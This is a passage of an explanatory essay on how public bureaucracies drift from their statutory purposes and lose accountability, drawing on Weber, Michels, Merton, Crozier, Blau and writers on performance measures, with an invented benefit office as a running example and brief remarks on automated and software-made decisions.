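# How bureaucracies that automate their procedures drift from their purposes and lose accountability

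## What it means for an agency to drift from its purpose

Public agencies serve purposes set by a legislature or government, such as paying pensions, inspecting food or deciding who may enter a country. To do this for thousands or millions of people, they rely on procedures that specify who does what, in what order and on what evidence. Agencies have long used machines for this work. In *Bureaucracy*, Raso and Adelmant describe a device that sped up the tabulation of the 1890 United States census, and they date the spread of information technology across governments to the 1970s. Today, software also decides individual cases in many agencies.

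One worry is that staff come to serve the procedure and lose sight of the purpose. Another is that outsiders can no longer find anyone who answers for the results. Opinion is divided on how automation affects either problem. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) reviews literature that credits automation with efficiency and consistent decisions, but also blames it for biased data, lost transparency and too little room for judgement in individual cases.

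### A benefit office and its target

A hypothetical office pays an allowance to people too ill to work. Its purpose, set by statute, is to pay the right people promptly. Under its procedure, an applicant sends in a form, a doctor's note and a recent payslip, and an official checks them and decides. To judge how well the office is doing, the ministry counts the days from application to decision, because checking whether the right people were paid would mean reopening files and tracing applicants. Days to decision is a *proxy measure*, something countable that stands in for a purpose that is hard to measure.

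Suppose 1,000 people apply in the first year. Of these, 700 send complete files, and officials decide them in 15 days. The other 300 leave something out, usually the payslip. Officials phone them, wait, and decide after 50 days. Of these 300 applicants, 240 qualify. The average decision time is 25.5 days, and the ministry complains. Then one team notices that a refusal counts as a decision. If an official refuses an incomplete file on day 5 and invites the applicant to start again, the file is recorded as decided in 5 days.

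In the second year officials treat 100 of the incomplete files this way, and by the fourth year all 300. Half of the qualifying people they turn away come back with a full file and get a decision in 15 days. The other half give up, as do the 60 who never qualified. So in the fourth year the office makes 1,120 decisions instead of 1,000, and the average wait has halved to 12.3 days. But 120 people who qualify go without the allowance, compared with 40 in the second year and none in the first.

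In *goal displacement*, people come to treat a rule, measure or procedure adopted as a means as an end in itself (Merton, 1957, *Social Theory and Social Structure*). *Institutional drift* is a gradual widening of the gap between an organisation's stated purpose and what it does, without an open decision to change the purpose. Both terms apply to the invented office, but either can occur without the other. Officials could prize a target for decades while the gap stayed the same size, and an office could drift without goal displacement because its budget no longer covers the phone calls.

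The example has real counterparts. *Goal Displacement*, a study of public schools in Texas, describes school districts that freely exempted certain pupils from standardised exams in the hope of raising the district's pass rate. The practice was associated with scarce resources and extreme demands on the schools, but the association does not show what caused it.

An official who decides to phone an applicant uses *discretion*, the freedom to decide how a general rule applies to a particular case. An agency is a *street-level bureaucracy* if its front-line officials make policy in practice through such choices, and a *system-level bureaucracy* if software decides cases and the software's designers hold the discretion. The early refusals also shifted work to the sick applicant, who now has to find out what is missing and start over. This adds to *administrative burden*, the time, paperwork and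 stress that people must bear to obtain what the law grants them. Raso and Adelmant describe burdens spreading in this way under Universal Credit, a British welfare programme. Claimants there file and update their own data online, and an employer's wrong wage report can lead to the suspension of a claimant's benefit.

### Three things that resemble drift

If parliament amends the statute so that people who submit their papers late lose the allowance, the same 120 people lose the same money. But this is not drift, even if the new law is cruel, because elected superiors have changed the purpose openly and voters can hold them accountable for it. The case is harder when a minister leaves the statute alone but tightens the target, knowing what officials will do to meet it. This still counts as drift, even though the pressure comes from above, because nobody has openly decided to change the purpose.

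A scheme may also be unlawful or badly designed from the start. If the ministry had launched the allowance with software that rejected every file with an empty field, 120 people might have gone unpaid in the first year and 120 in the fourth. This wide gap would remain constant. An inquiry would look for whoever approved the design, and would have less reason to study how incentives changed the office over time.

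The third is "policy drift", a term from political science. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) uses it for changes in a policy's effects that occur mainly because society changes while the policy's structure stays much the same. If the invented allowance stayed at the same sum for twenty years while prices doubled, the office could pay the right people on time every week and still protect them less and less.

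Hacker argues that such neglect is often deliberate. In 1974 the United States Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans. They then only had to block changes to the clause, and the states could do little as the number of uninsured people rose. Hacker concludes that blocking an update can be as political as making a cut, though he does not assume that every programme should adjust to new risks.

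Institutional drift is closer to what Hacker, following the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, calls *conversion*, in which people redirect an existing institution to new purposes from the inside. But conversion in Hacker's account is largely a deliberate strategy, whereas nobody in the benefit office wanted sick people to go unpaid. He expects conversion where officials or partners have wide discretion, the policy's supporters are weak, and the political system makes formal change difficult. Where formal change is difficult and the policy is also hard to change from within, he expects policy drift. Cash assistance for the poor is his example of a programme with a weak and fragmented constituency, which is one reason to look for problems in benefit offices.

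### Four questions to put to a case

These distinctions yield a test.

1. What was the purpose?
2. What did the procedure reward?
3. What did the agency do?
4. Did the gap between purpose and conduct widen over time?

The four questions have clear answers for the invented office: prompt payment to those who qualify, quick decisions of any sort, early refusals, and a rise from 0 to 40 to 120 qualifying people unpaid. The answers are seldom as clear for real agencies. The fourth question requires figures from before the change, and an agency that records only how many days its decisions take has no record of who gave up. Without such figures, an investigator can show that an agency fails its purpose today but not whether it ever did better.

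A benefits office told to "pay the right people promptly" already has two aims that conflict, since checking claims takes time. Real statutes tend to add more, such as deterring fraud, containing costs or getting people back to work, and legislators can agree on the list without agreeing on the ranking. If a critic objects to early refusals, the head of the office can then reply that they serve accuracy, because nobody should pay an unsupported claim. Hacker argues that policies without clear overarching aims are easier to convert to new purposes. If that is right, the same lack of clear aims that lets an agency drift also makes it harder for an outsider to prove that it has drifted.

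People can disagree about what works as well as about what an agency should aim for. Roehl and Crompvoets studied four policy areas in Denmark and rated each on how much people dispute which outcomes are desirable and, separately, which measures produce them. Helping people on long-term sick leave return to work scored high on both. In a field like that, two observers who agree on the purpose and watch the same officials may still disagree about whether the officials are serving it.

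A partial remedy is to run the test under every serious reading of the purpose. In the invented office, the gap widens if the aim is to pay quickly. It also widens if the aim is accuracy, because the 120 wrongful outcomes are errors regardless of the paperwork. If the aim is to save money, there is no gap. Someone who alleges drift must then show from the statute or the debates behind it that saving money was not the purpose, and may fail to convince others.

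### Who has to answer

Drift and loss of accountability can each happen without the other, so accountability needs its own definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, who may be an official or an agency, has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, resignation or bad publicity.

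For Bovens, accountability requires consequences to be possible, even if none follow. Publishing data is not enough to make an agency accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the data. Consulting the public is not enough either, because people give their views before a decision and nobody has to justify anything afterwards.

The relation runs through information, questioning, judgement and consequences, and it can break at each stage while the others hold.

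**Information.** The benefit office sends the ministry accurate figures on days and decisions but none on the people who gave up. Commercial software can make it even harder for outsiders to get information. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc 2020) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company kept its method secret, so the ProPublica journalists who accused the program of bias against black defendants had to find the pattern by comparing its scores with later reoffending. The company disputed their finding using a different standard of fairness, and outsiders could not settle the matter by reading the code.

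An oversight body that questions officials about an automated decision may have all the data and still get no explanation, because the officials do not know why the software produced the result. Engineers can build a second, simpler program to explain the first, but Busuioc points out that such explanations are approximations and may rest on different variables from the original. She would rather have public bodies buy models that people can read. She cites research in which models with two or three variables predicted as well as the COMPAS program did with 137. For COMPAS at least, this is evidence against the usual objection that readable models predict less well.

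A forum needs a standard to judge an agency, and different forums use different standards. An auditor might commend the benefit office for its speed while a court finds its refusals unlawful. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes.

Many ombudsmen can expose a failure but cannot order a remedy, and depend on parliament to press the minister. There may also be nobody to hold responsible. Decisions pass through many people, and people leave before their ideas take effect, so an agency's conduct comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". This is what he means by the problem of many hands. An oversight body can hold the organisation liable as a whole, blame whoever is at the top, blame every member, or work out what each person contributed. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, but it requires knowledge that outsiders lack. Software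 involves still more people: Raso and Adelmant add designers, programmers and the claimants who type in their own data, and they describe officials and their tools as "co-deciders".

More accountability does not always reduce drift. Bovens warns that overly rigorous control can turn agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies, and that too much emphasis on integrity can make them less able to reflect on what they do. In the invented office, the trouble began when the ministry introduced its target to check on the staff.

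### What counts as automation

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) defines automating decision-making as handing a cognitive or decisional task from a human, who can be held accountable, to a machine process that humans have designed. The duty to explain cannot be handed over with the task. Busuioc likewise places responsibility with the companies that supply a system and the public bodies that buy and use it.

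Automation techniques differ in ways that affect drift. With *fixed rules in code*, somebody has written down the conditions for each result, such as refusal if the payslip field is empty. A person who can read the code can trace a result to a line in it, and the same file gets the same result until someone edits the rule.

A *statistical score*, such as the likelihood that a claim contains an error, comes from a model that has learned patterns from past cases. Designers choose the data and the outcome to predict, but no one sets the model's weights by hand. The model learns them from past cases, so past practice becomes part of the new procedure. Busuioc describes a loop in policing, where a wrong prediction of high crime sends more officers to a district, they make more arrests there, and the arrests become training data that confirm the prediction. In the same way, a model trained on the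 benefit office's fourth-year decisions would learn to treat early refusal as the correct answer.

A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An office can use one to summarise a file, draft a letter or propose a decision, and its answer may vary with the wording of the request. An *agent* is a language model connected to other software so it can carry out a series of steps, such as opening a file, requesting a payslip and recording the outcome.

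The software's role is separate from its technique. In an *automated decision*, software settles the case without a human judging it. In *decision support*, it scores, ranks, summarises or recommends, and an official formally decides. Technique and role were only loosely related in the Danish systems that Roehl and Crompvoets studied.

| Policy area | Decisions a year (approx.) | Main techniques | Role of the software |
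|---|---|---|---|
| Illness benefits | 40,000 | Coded rules | Decides most cases, suggests steps in the rest |
| Return to work | 120,000 | Coded rules, automated routine steps | Suggests steps to officials |
| Farm subsidies | 37,000 | Image recognition, machine learning, coded rules | Decides most cases, suggests steps in the rest |
| Property valuation | 1,700,000 | Machine learning, coded rules | Decides most cases, suggests steps in the rest |

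In the three areas with automated decisions, software settled 70 to 80 per cent of cases, although the systems for illness benefits and property valuation were still being introduced. Coded rules appear in every row, including the one where officials handle every case.

One system can also decide some cases itself and send the rest to officials. Raso and Adelmant describe a Canadian tool that sorts tourist visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens. It automatically approves those with low-risk characteristics and sends officials only the ones it flags. Applicants whose cases reach an official have therefore already drawn suspicion, and they may never learn why.

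Decision support leaves the official with an *override*, the power to replace the system's result in a case. But *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available contrary evidence, can reduce the official's role to signing off on that output. Busuioc therefore holds that a forum must examine both how the software reached its output and what part the output played in the official's decision. In 2020 she also read the safeguards on automated decisions in the European Union's data protection law as covering only decisions made solely by software, which excluded most high-stakes uses in government because an official formally decides.

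## 1911 to 1964: why officials come to serve the rules

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote the account of bureaucracy that later writers on goal displacement set out to correct. It is an *ideal type*, a deliberately simplified model for comparison with real organisations. As Merton summarises it, every official has fixed duties and a place in a hierarchy. Superiors appoint officials for their technical qualifications, and officials follow general rules for sorting cases into categories and treating each category. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) adds that officials must keep their household strictly separate from their profession, and so need regular employment and a pension.

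Weber thought bureaucracy beat other forms of organisation on precision, speed and cost. In a Vienna speech, printed as *Max Weber on Social Bureaucratization* (Weber, 1909), he called its technical superiority as certain as that of machine tools over manual work. Bureaucratic rules also let anyone who knows the rule and the facts predict the decision. They bind superiors as well as subordinates, which Merton counts as a protection against arbitrary orders.

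In the same speech, in the translation printed as *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, Weber warns that if people took faultless technical administration as "the highest and only goal", they would have no reason to want anything except a hierarchy of officials who work as "soullessly" as a machine. Some of his listeners shouted "Nonsense". Weber worried that bureaucracy would succeed and that people would forget there were other standards to judge it by. His warning already describes a means replacing an end, though in a whole society rather than in one office.

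Merton complains that Weber discusses almost exclusively what bureaucracy achieves. This is a fair criticism of Weber's model but less fair to Weber himself, and *Weberian Bureaucracy* suggests that many who cite him may have read only parts of his work. In his main text on bureaucracy, Weber also remarks that an office tends to continue after it has fulfilled its task. He does not treat this as a fault, but his younger colleague Robert Michels did and tried to explain it.

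### Leaders who live on the organisation

Michels studied the German Social Democratic Party, which he knew from the inside. The party wanted to make Germany democratic and claimed to govern itself democratically. In a 1911 book, excerpted in English as *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), he argued that its leaders nevertheless ruled its members, and that the same would happen in any organisation that grew large.

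He starts by arguing that ten thousand people cannot meet regularly, hear a speaker or investigate a quarrel between two members, so they appoint delegates. At first they control these delegates closely. An early league of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect its chief, who could not negotiate wages without written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions picked delegates by lot or in rotation.

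As the work gets harder, a delegate has to know the law, write letters and speak in public, so members can no longer leave the choice to chance. By 1906 the German socialists had a school in Berlin to train officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were experienced employees of the movement, 49 found posts in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Members who once inspected the accounts now read summary reports. Under the rules the leader is still an employee who takes instructions and can be dismissed, but members no longer know enough to judge him.

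To explain why the party's aims also change, Michels looked at how its officials live. Drochon sets out this reasoning in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy*. A worker who becomes a salaried official stops living as a worker does and depends on the party for a living. He therefore puts the party's survival ahead of its programme, often with the best intentions. Michels later applied this reasoning to the First World War. He argued that Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the war, although their ideology suggested they should, because their existence depended on the national state.

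Weber read an advance copy of Michels's book in December 1910 and sent him a list of objections, which Drochon thinks still contains most of the case against the book. Michels held that power is always conservative, and Weber replied that the Jacobins had used theirs to make a revolution. Weber also denied that domination goes only one way. A shoemaker and his customer each have a hold over the other, the shoemaker because he knows how to make shoes and the customer because he pays.

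The most damaging objection for the study of drift is Drochon's report that many party members seem to have wanted better living conditions. Michels regarded the turn from revolution to that goal as a betrayal by the leaders. If the members did want it, the leaders were departing from the party's programme while serving the people the party was for. Drochon also passes on the point that "Who says organisation, says oligarchy", the sentence that made Michels famous in English, is stronger than the German, which describes a *tendency* to oligarchy.

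In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman agreed with Michels that all organisations have oligarchic tendencies. They studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union whose members could and did vote their leaders out, and asked what forces had held these tendencies in check there. They interviewed more than 400 members.

One condition they found was that the local unions valued their independence when they founded the national union, and kept guarding that independence afterwards. Another was that organised factions competed in the national union's elections and were always willing to expose each other's misdeeds. Members also had similar backgrounds and standing, so a defeated officer could go back to printing without a steep fall in standing. Michels's students in Berlin had more to lose, and he describes those who returned to manual labour as resentful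 of the party that had educated them.

The printers' union is a counterexample to Michels's iron law, but it fits a weaker version of his claim. Drochon points out that Michels named competition between parties as a remedy in the 1915 English edition. He had removed the passage by 1925, when he was moving towards Italian fascism.

Public agencies have few of the printers' safeguards. Claimants do not elect the head of a benefits office, and no rival team inside it would publish the figures that its managers leave out. Parliaments, courts and auditors provide some of these checks from outside, but they often depend on the agency for information. Two parts of Michels's argument about parties therefore also apply to agencies. Officials depend on the agency's survival for their livelihoods, and they know more about its work than the people who instruct them.

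### Merton's four steps

Michels wrote about leaders. In a 1940 essay, Merton asked why ordinary officials, who do not run an organisation and may gain nothing from a pointless refusal, come to serve the rules. He summarises his answer in four steps.

1. An effective bureaucracy needs officials to respond reliably, so it demands strict devotion to regulations.
2. This devotion turns the rules into absolutes, and officials no longer see them as relative to a set of purposes.
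3. Officials then adapt badly to special conditions that the authors of the rules did not clearly foresee.
4. The very elements that make for efficiency in general therefore produce inefficiency in specific cases.

Most of the theory depends on the second step, which Merton explains by emotion. Instructions alone do not produce discipline, so an organisation must also instil feelings such as devotion to duty and a keen sense of the limits of one's authority. To be safe, it instils more of these feelings than the work strictly requires, as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Officials then transfer the feelings from the aims of the organisation to the details of conduct that the rules prescribe.

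Merton borrows the term *trained incapacity* from the economist Thorstein Veblen to describe skills that become blind spots when conditions change. He gives the example of chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings. When the same bell is later used to call them to slaughter, the chickens that learned best are the most likely to come.

The career structure reinforces officials' attachment to the rules. Officials can expect a job for life, promotion by seniority, regular pay rises and a pension. These rewards encourage disciplined conduct, but Merton argues that they also make people timid and over-concerned with the letter of the rules. Because seniority decides promotion, colleagues hardly compete, and they develop a solidarity they can turn against clients or elected superiors. Merton repeats an observation that officials who feel slighted by a new minister may withhold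 details from him, so that he makes mistakes he then has to answer for. If he tries to control everything, they may bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. Dissatisfied clients of a public monopoly cannot go to a competitor, as a private firm's customers usually can.

Merton thinks officials resist change partly out of self-interest, but that pride in their craft may explain more of their resistance than privilege does. A procedure introduced for technical reasons can come to seem sacred, and an attempt to change it then looks like an attack on the people who have mastered it.

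His best-known example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. He then joined Byrd's Antarctic expedition, travelling on a ship under the American flag and staying at the expedition's base, Little America, in a region that the United States had some claim to. The authorities ruled that he had been out of the country and refused him his citizenship papers.

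The refusal illustrates Merton's third and fourth steps well. Whoever wrote the residence rule was surely not thinking of polar expeditions, and the rule shut out a man who had served an American venture. But the case is poor evidence for the second step. The naturalisation bureau said it had no authority to prejudge an international question by treating Little America as American soil. An official with no emotional attachment to rules could have decided the same way, out of caution or because the argument was sound. A single ruling also cannot show whether the bureau was becoming more rigid.

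### Bargains over the rules

Crozier (1964), in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, found a gap in Merton's account. If rigid conduct brings poor results and managers respond with more control, rigidity should grow without limit, and it is unclear why anyone would keep such a system. Two of Merton's American successors, Philip Selznick and Alvin Gouldner, had supplied parts of an answer.

Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. The Authority needed local support and made a principle of working through local institutions. It left much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the better-off farmers. Selznick called this *co-optation*, where an organisation protects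 itself by giving possible opponents a share in its decisions.

The Authority got its support, and its aims changed. Its agricultural staff sided with their partners against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers. The Authority also retreated from an early policy of keeping a protective belt of public land around its reservoirs. Congress had not told it to favour prosperous farmers. Of all the classic studies, this one comes closest to describing institutional drift. The Authority was adapting to the people whose cooperation it needed, which explains the change without Merton's appeal to emotions or Michels's appeal to salaries.

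Crozier read Selznick's account as showing two ways in which the Authority kept its internal problems within bounds. One was co-optation, and the other was a shared ideology that secured a minimum of loyalty at every level. On this reading, co-optation diverted the Authority from its purpose but also helped hold it together. A reformer who wanted to end co-optation would first have had to find another source of support.

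In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), Gouldner studied a gypsum mine and factory where a new manager began to enforce rules that his predecessor had let slide. Gouldner noticed that workers also learn from a rule backed by punishment how little they can do without getting into trouble. A worker with no interest in the job does only that much. The supervisor sees the low effort and watches more closely, and the workers resent it. Impersonal rules relieve the resentment, because the supervisor can present himself as merely applying them. But the rules again define the minimum, so effort stays low and the supervisor again has a reason to watch.

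This mechanism works on people who do not care about the rules. Merton's official treats the rule as sacred, while Gouldner's worker treats it as something to put up with, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart by their conduct alone. Gouldner also found that supervisors and workers both used the rules to bargain. A supervisor could overlook a violation in return for goodwill, and workers could insist on a rule when it suited them.

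Crozier built on this idea of bargaining by studying two French public organisations, a clerical agency and a state industrial monopoly. He identified four elements that sustain one another.

Impersonal rules prescribed nearly every task. Competitive examinations decided who moved to a higher category, and seniority decided transfers and promotions within each category. Superiors had little power to reward or punish, so employees were safe from favouritism.

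**Centralised decisions.** When no rule covers a decision, the organisation moves it upwards, away from everyone it affects, to keep it free of personal pressure. The power to solve a problem then belongs to people who lack first-hand knowledge of it, rather than to those who have it.

Each category of staff deals mainly with its own members, who press one another to conform. The group defends its own task as though it were the purpose of the whole organisation, because this strengthens its bargaining position against other groups.

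Rules cannot cover everything, and whoever controls the exceptions gains influence. In the industrial monopoly, maintenance workers gained it because machines still broke down and production workers could not repair them.

The elements form a circle when something goes wrong. For example, benefit officials might be free to decide which applicants to phone about a missing payslip, and some applicants might complain of unequal treatment. The officials do not want to be blamed for a personal judgement, and headquarters does not want to hand out favours. So headquarters issues a rule that lists when to phone, rather than trusting the officials and discussing the hard cases with them. Then an applicant whose employer has gone bankrupt does not fit the list, more complaints arrive, and headquarters makes the list longer. In Crozier's words, the failure of a rule creates pressure to make it "more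 complete, more precise, and more binding".

Crozier defines a bureaucratic organisation as one that cannot correct its behaviour by learning from its errors. He also answers his question to Merton. Groups tolerate the system because it protects them, and its decay is limited because serious failures eventually force a crisis. Reform then comes from the top and applies everywhere at once, including in places that had no problem. Crozier expected long periods of routine broken by short upheavals, and he thought the upheavals often left the organisation more centralised than before. An investigator who measured such an agency only during a quiet period could wrongly conclude that it was stable.

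Crozier also disagreed with Merton about motives. A clerk who follows instructions to the letter may want protection from harsh treatment if something goes wrong. Crozier observed that many large private firms regulate tasks just as minutely without producing much ritualism, and he explained this by how people advance in their careers. Clinging to procedure harms people who advance by showing that they understand the firm's wider goals, but helps those who advance only with their group. If he is right, an agency could reduce goal displacement by changing how it promotes people while keeping its rules. However, he presented no data for the comparison with private firms.

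Crozier did not think goal displacement was bound to grow. He argued that it had been more likely in earlier organisations, which drilled people for life and punished them severely, and that modern ones need less conformity to get equally good results because they understand human behaviour better and can predict it more easily.

### When a new goal is an improvement

Some organisations outlive their purpose without having drifted from it. In *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that raised money through local volunteers to fight polio. The foundation financed the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, and in 1955 a large trial showed that the vaccine worked. The foundation had a national network of volunteers and would soon no longer be needed to fight polio.

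The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis could have closed, but in 1958, the year after Sills's book appeared, it announced that it would extend its work to other conditions, including birth defects. Michels would have explained this by the staff's need for an organisation to pay them. Sills saw such a change as a *succession of goals*, in which an organisation that has achieved one aim takes up another. Both descriptions can be true, since the staff may have wanted to keep their jobs and their continued work may still have helped children with birth defects.

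The foundation changed its purpose openly, and donors who cared only about polio could stop giving, so the change does not count as institutional drift, whatever its staff wanted. The Tennessee Valley Authority, by contrast, kept its stated purpose while its conduct moved away from it. Both organisations may have acted to preserve themselves, so that motive cannot separate drift from adaptation. Openness is a better test, but it is harder to apply to a public agency, because taxpayers cannot withdraw their contributions and an official announcement may leave out what matters.

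### How far the case studies reach

The evidence behind these theories is thin, given how heavily later writers have relied on it. Michels concentrated on one party, and his first-hand experience came largely from its small branch in Marburg, where, Drochon notes, craftsmen outnumbered the industrial workers typical of the big cities. Selznick and Gouldner each studied one organisation. Crozier studied two and warned that his findings reflected specifically French conditions. Merton's essay relies on examples and other people's observations rather than systematic data. Peter Blau's 1955 book on an American employment agency came closer to measurement because the agency kept counts of what its officials did.

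A single case can show that a mechanism is possible and how its parts connect, but not how common it is. It can also disprove a claim about all organisations, as the case of the printers did. None of these authors compared a large number of agencies, some with strict rules and some with loose ones, or used the same measure to track the gap between purpose and conduct over many years. They also chose organisations that promised to be interesting, so the literature was unlikely to include the many offices where officials follow sensible rules for sensible reasons.

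How much drift an analyst finds depends as much on the choice of purpose as on the choice of case. Michels judged his party against the goal of revolution, but it looks fairly successful if judged by its members' living conditions. The Authority that Selznick studied was supposed to develop the region, conserve its land and work with local people. Its alliance with the agricultural colleges served the last aim but damaged others, so an analyst who ranks local cooperation first will find much less drift there than one who ranks conservation first.

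Crozier seems to avoid this difficulty by asking whether an organisation learns from its errors rather than whether it has kept to its original aim, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an error. The invented benefit office learned very well by the standard of the early-refusal scheme's manager, who would have counted a slow decision as an error and a quick refusal as a success.

### Merton's steps without sentiment

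Merton was writing about human beings, and how much of his argument depends on that matters for automation. Suppose the naturalisation bureau had used a rule-based program that refused every applicant whose record showed less than five years of continuous residence.

As in Merton's first step, the bureau would still want reliable results, but the program would deliver them without examinations, pensions or a sense of duty. Nobody would need to instil more devotion than the work requires, so the safety margin in Merton's bridge comparison would disappear.

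The second step could not happen in a program, because a program has no feelings that could move from a purpose to a rule. But the result Merton feared would exist from the first day, because the program would contain the rule without the reason for it, unless a designer had found a way to write the reason into the code. Goal displacement in the strict sense would still require people, so one would have to look for it among the designers who wrote the rule and the managers who decide whether to change it.

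The third and fourth steps don't depend on sentiment, only on a fixed rule and a case that its authors did not foresee. A program applying the same rule would also have refused Balchen, and more quickly. A clerk could at least have noticed that a man on an American expedition had hardly abandoned the United States, and could have told a superior. Trained incapacity also persists under automation, since a statistical model trained on past cases can give bad results when conditions change, even though no pride or habit is involved.

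Part of Crozier's circle survives automation. Software removes the bargaining between people, but programmers can still respond to a failed rule by adding another, and their exceptions can pile up as headquarters' circulars do. Crozier also discussed the *grève du zèle*, a strike in which French public servants could paralyse a service by obeying every regulation exactly. On ordinary days, then, they must have been departing from the regulations to keep the service running. Software follows its coded rules exactly every day, so an agency that replaces its clerks with software may lose many small, unrecorded departures from the rules that had kept its services working.

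On the same theory, software has advantages over officials, because it has no career to protect or colleagues to shield and cannot trade leniency for goodwill as Gouldner's supervisors did. Once managers agree on a better rule, programmers can introduce it in every office at once, without retraining thousands of people who were proud of the old one. This would remove much of the resistance that Merton and Crozier described, provided managers find out that the old rule is failing. Balchen was famous, but most applicants are not, and an agency with no clerk handling their files needs some other way to hear about them.

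## 1955 to 2006: how measures and layers of management displace a purpose

Managers who do not handle cases usually track the work by counting it. In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), the sociologist Peter Blau, who had learned from Merton, described how counting affected the staff of a US state employment agency. Interviewers there took job openings from employers and tried to fill them with unemployed people.

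At first the agency counted only interviews. Interviewers could raise their number by keeping conversations short, and lowered it by spending an hour looking for a suitable job. A new head of department therefore introduced a fuller record, which also covered how many clients each interviewer sent to employers, how many of those clients got the job (a *placement*), and the ratios between these numbers. The agency existed to place people in work, so the new record came much closer to its purpose. Interviewers paid more attention to placements, but some placements helped nobody. When a factory laid people off briefly, an interviewer could refer them to the jobs they were about to return to anyway and take the credit.

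The record also gave interviewers a reason to work against each other. They were supposed to share the openings they received, but a placement counted only for the person who made it, so some hid an opening until a suitable client of their own turned up. Blau compared two sections with about a dozen interviewers between them. Hoarding was common in the section where the supervisor relied heavily on the record when rating staff, while interviewers shared openings in the section where the supervisor gave it less weight.

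Within the competitive section, the interviewers who hoarded the most job openings tended to do well. Yet the section as a whole filled only about three-fifths of its openings, while the cooperative section filled about two-thirds. Hoarding raised an interviewer's own count but lowered the section's total, because colleagues could not offer the hidden openings to their clients.

A dozen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the sections also differed in job security and training. But the same measures applied to both sections, so the measures alone cannot explain the difference between them, and how a supervisor uses a measure may matter as much as what it counts.

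### Four warnings about measures

In 1956, V. F. Ridgway drew on the agency Blau studied to warn about performance measures in general. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, Ridgway found that single measures, sets of several measures, and composites that combine several measures into one score all had undesirable consequences. A single measure, such as a count of interviews, can leave out most of the job. With several measures, staff still have to judge how to divide their time between them, and a composite only shifts that judgement to whoever sets the weights.

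According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a web page named after Ridgway's paper, later writers most often quote his point that staff are likely to read a figure as a definition of what matters in their job, even if managers collect it purely for information and attach no reward to it. Ridgway thought measures were useful but objected to using them indiscriminately. According to Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*, the business slogan in its title probably goes back to his paper, so a popular argument for measuring more may have come from a warning to be careful.

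Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) argued that people mostly do what their organisation rewards, and that many organisations reward something other than what they want. One of its examples is an orphanage whose budget and staff depend on how many children live there. The director is supposed to find homes for the children, but loses funding and standing with each adoption.

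Another example is an insurance company that tried to reward accurate payment of surgical claims by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments. The company also tracked how many claims its staff paid within two days, so writing to a doctor for more information hurt their record as well. The staff understood the company's aims and falsified no figures, but they concluded that they should pay doubtful claims.

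In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the narrower claim now known as Goodhart's law, that a regular pattern in past figures tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control events. The Bank had tried to steer the money supply using the past relationship between interest rates and the demand for money, and that relationship had broken down. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) quote the law from a 1984 reprint and attribute the breakdown to people changing their conduct once they know that others will use the data to control them. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a broader version written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

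In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to corrupt the activity it is supposed to monitor. He compared Chicago's election results with its census. The election results had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes and hardly at all on the census.

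Campbell's example from policing shows both kinds of corruption. Some police departments were under pressure to raise their *clearance rate*, the share of recorded crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could bargain for a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including ones he had not committed. These confessions made the clearance rate less accurate and meant that a burglar who confessed to more crimes could receive a lighter punishment. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

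The four claims predict different things, though people often treat them as one law. The invented benefit office, where officials refused incomplete files early to shorten the average decision time, can illustrate the differences.

| Author | When the trouble starts | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Ridgway | Staff learn that managers are counting something | Officials come to see speed as their job, even before the ministry complains |
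| Kerr | The organisation rewards one thing and wants another | Officials refuse files because the ministry praises speed, though it wants correct payments |
| Goodhart | Someone uses a statistical relationship for control | Short waits used to go with good service, and no longer do |
| Campbell | Someone uses an indicator to make decisions, and more use brings more trouble | The recorded wait becomes misleading, and sick people go unpaid |

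The remedies differ too. If Kerr is right, the ministry can fix the problem by rewarding correct payments, provided it can identify them. Goodhart's law suggests that the new measure will also lose some of its value once the ministry relies on it. Campbell expected a combination of imperfect indicators to help, but noted that Ridgway doubted this.

### When managers can count only one task

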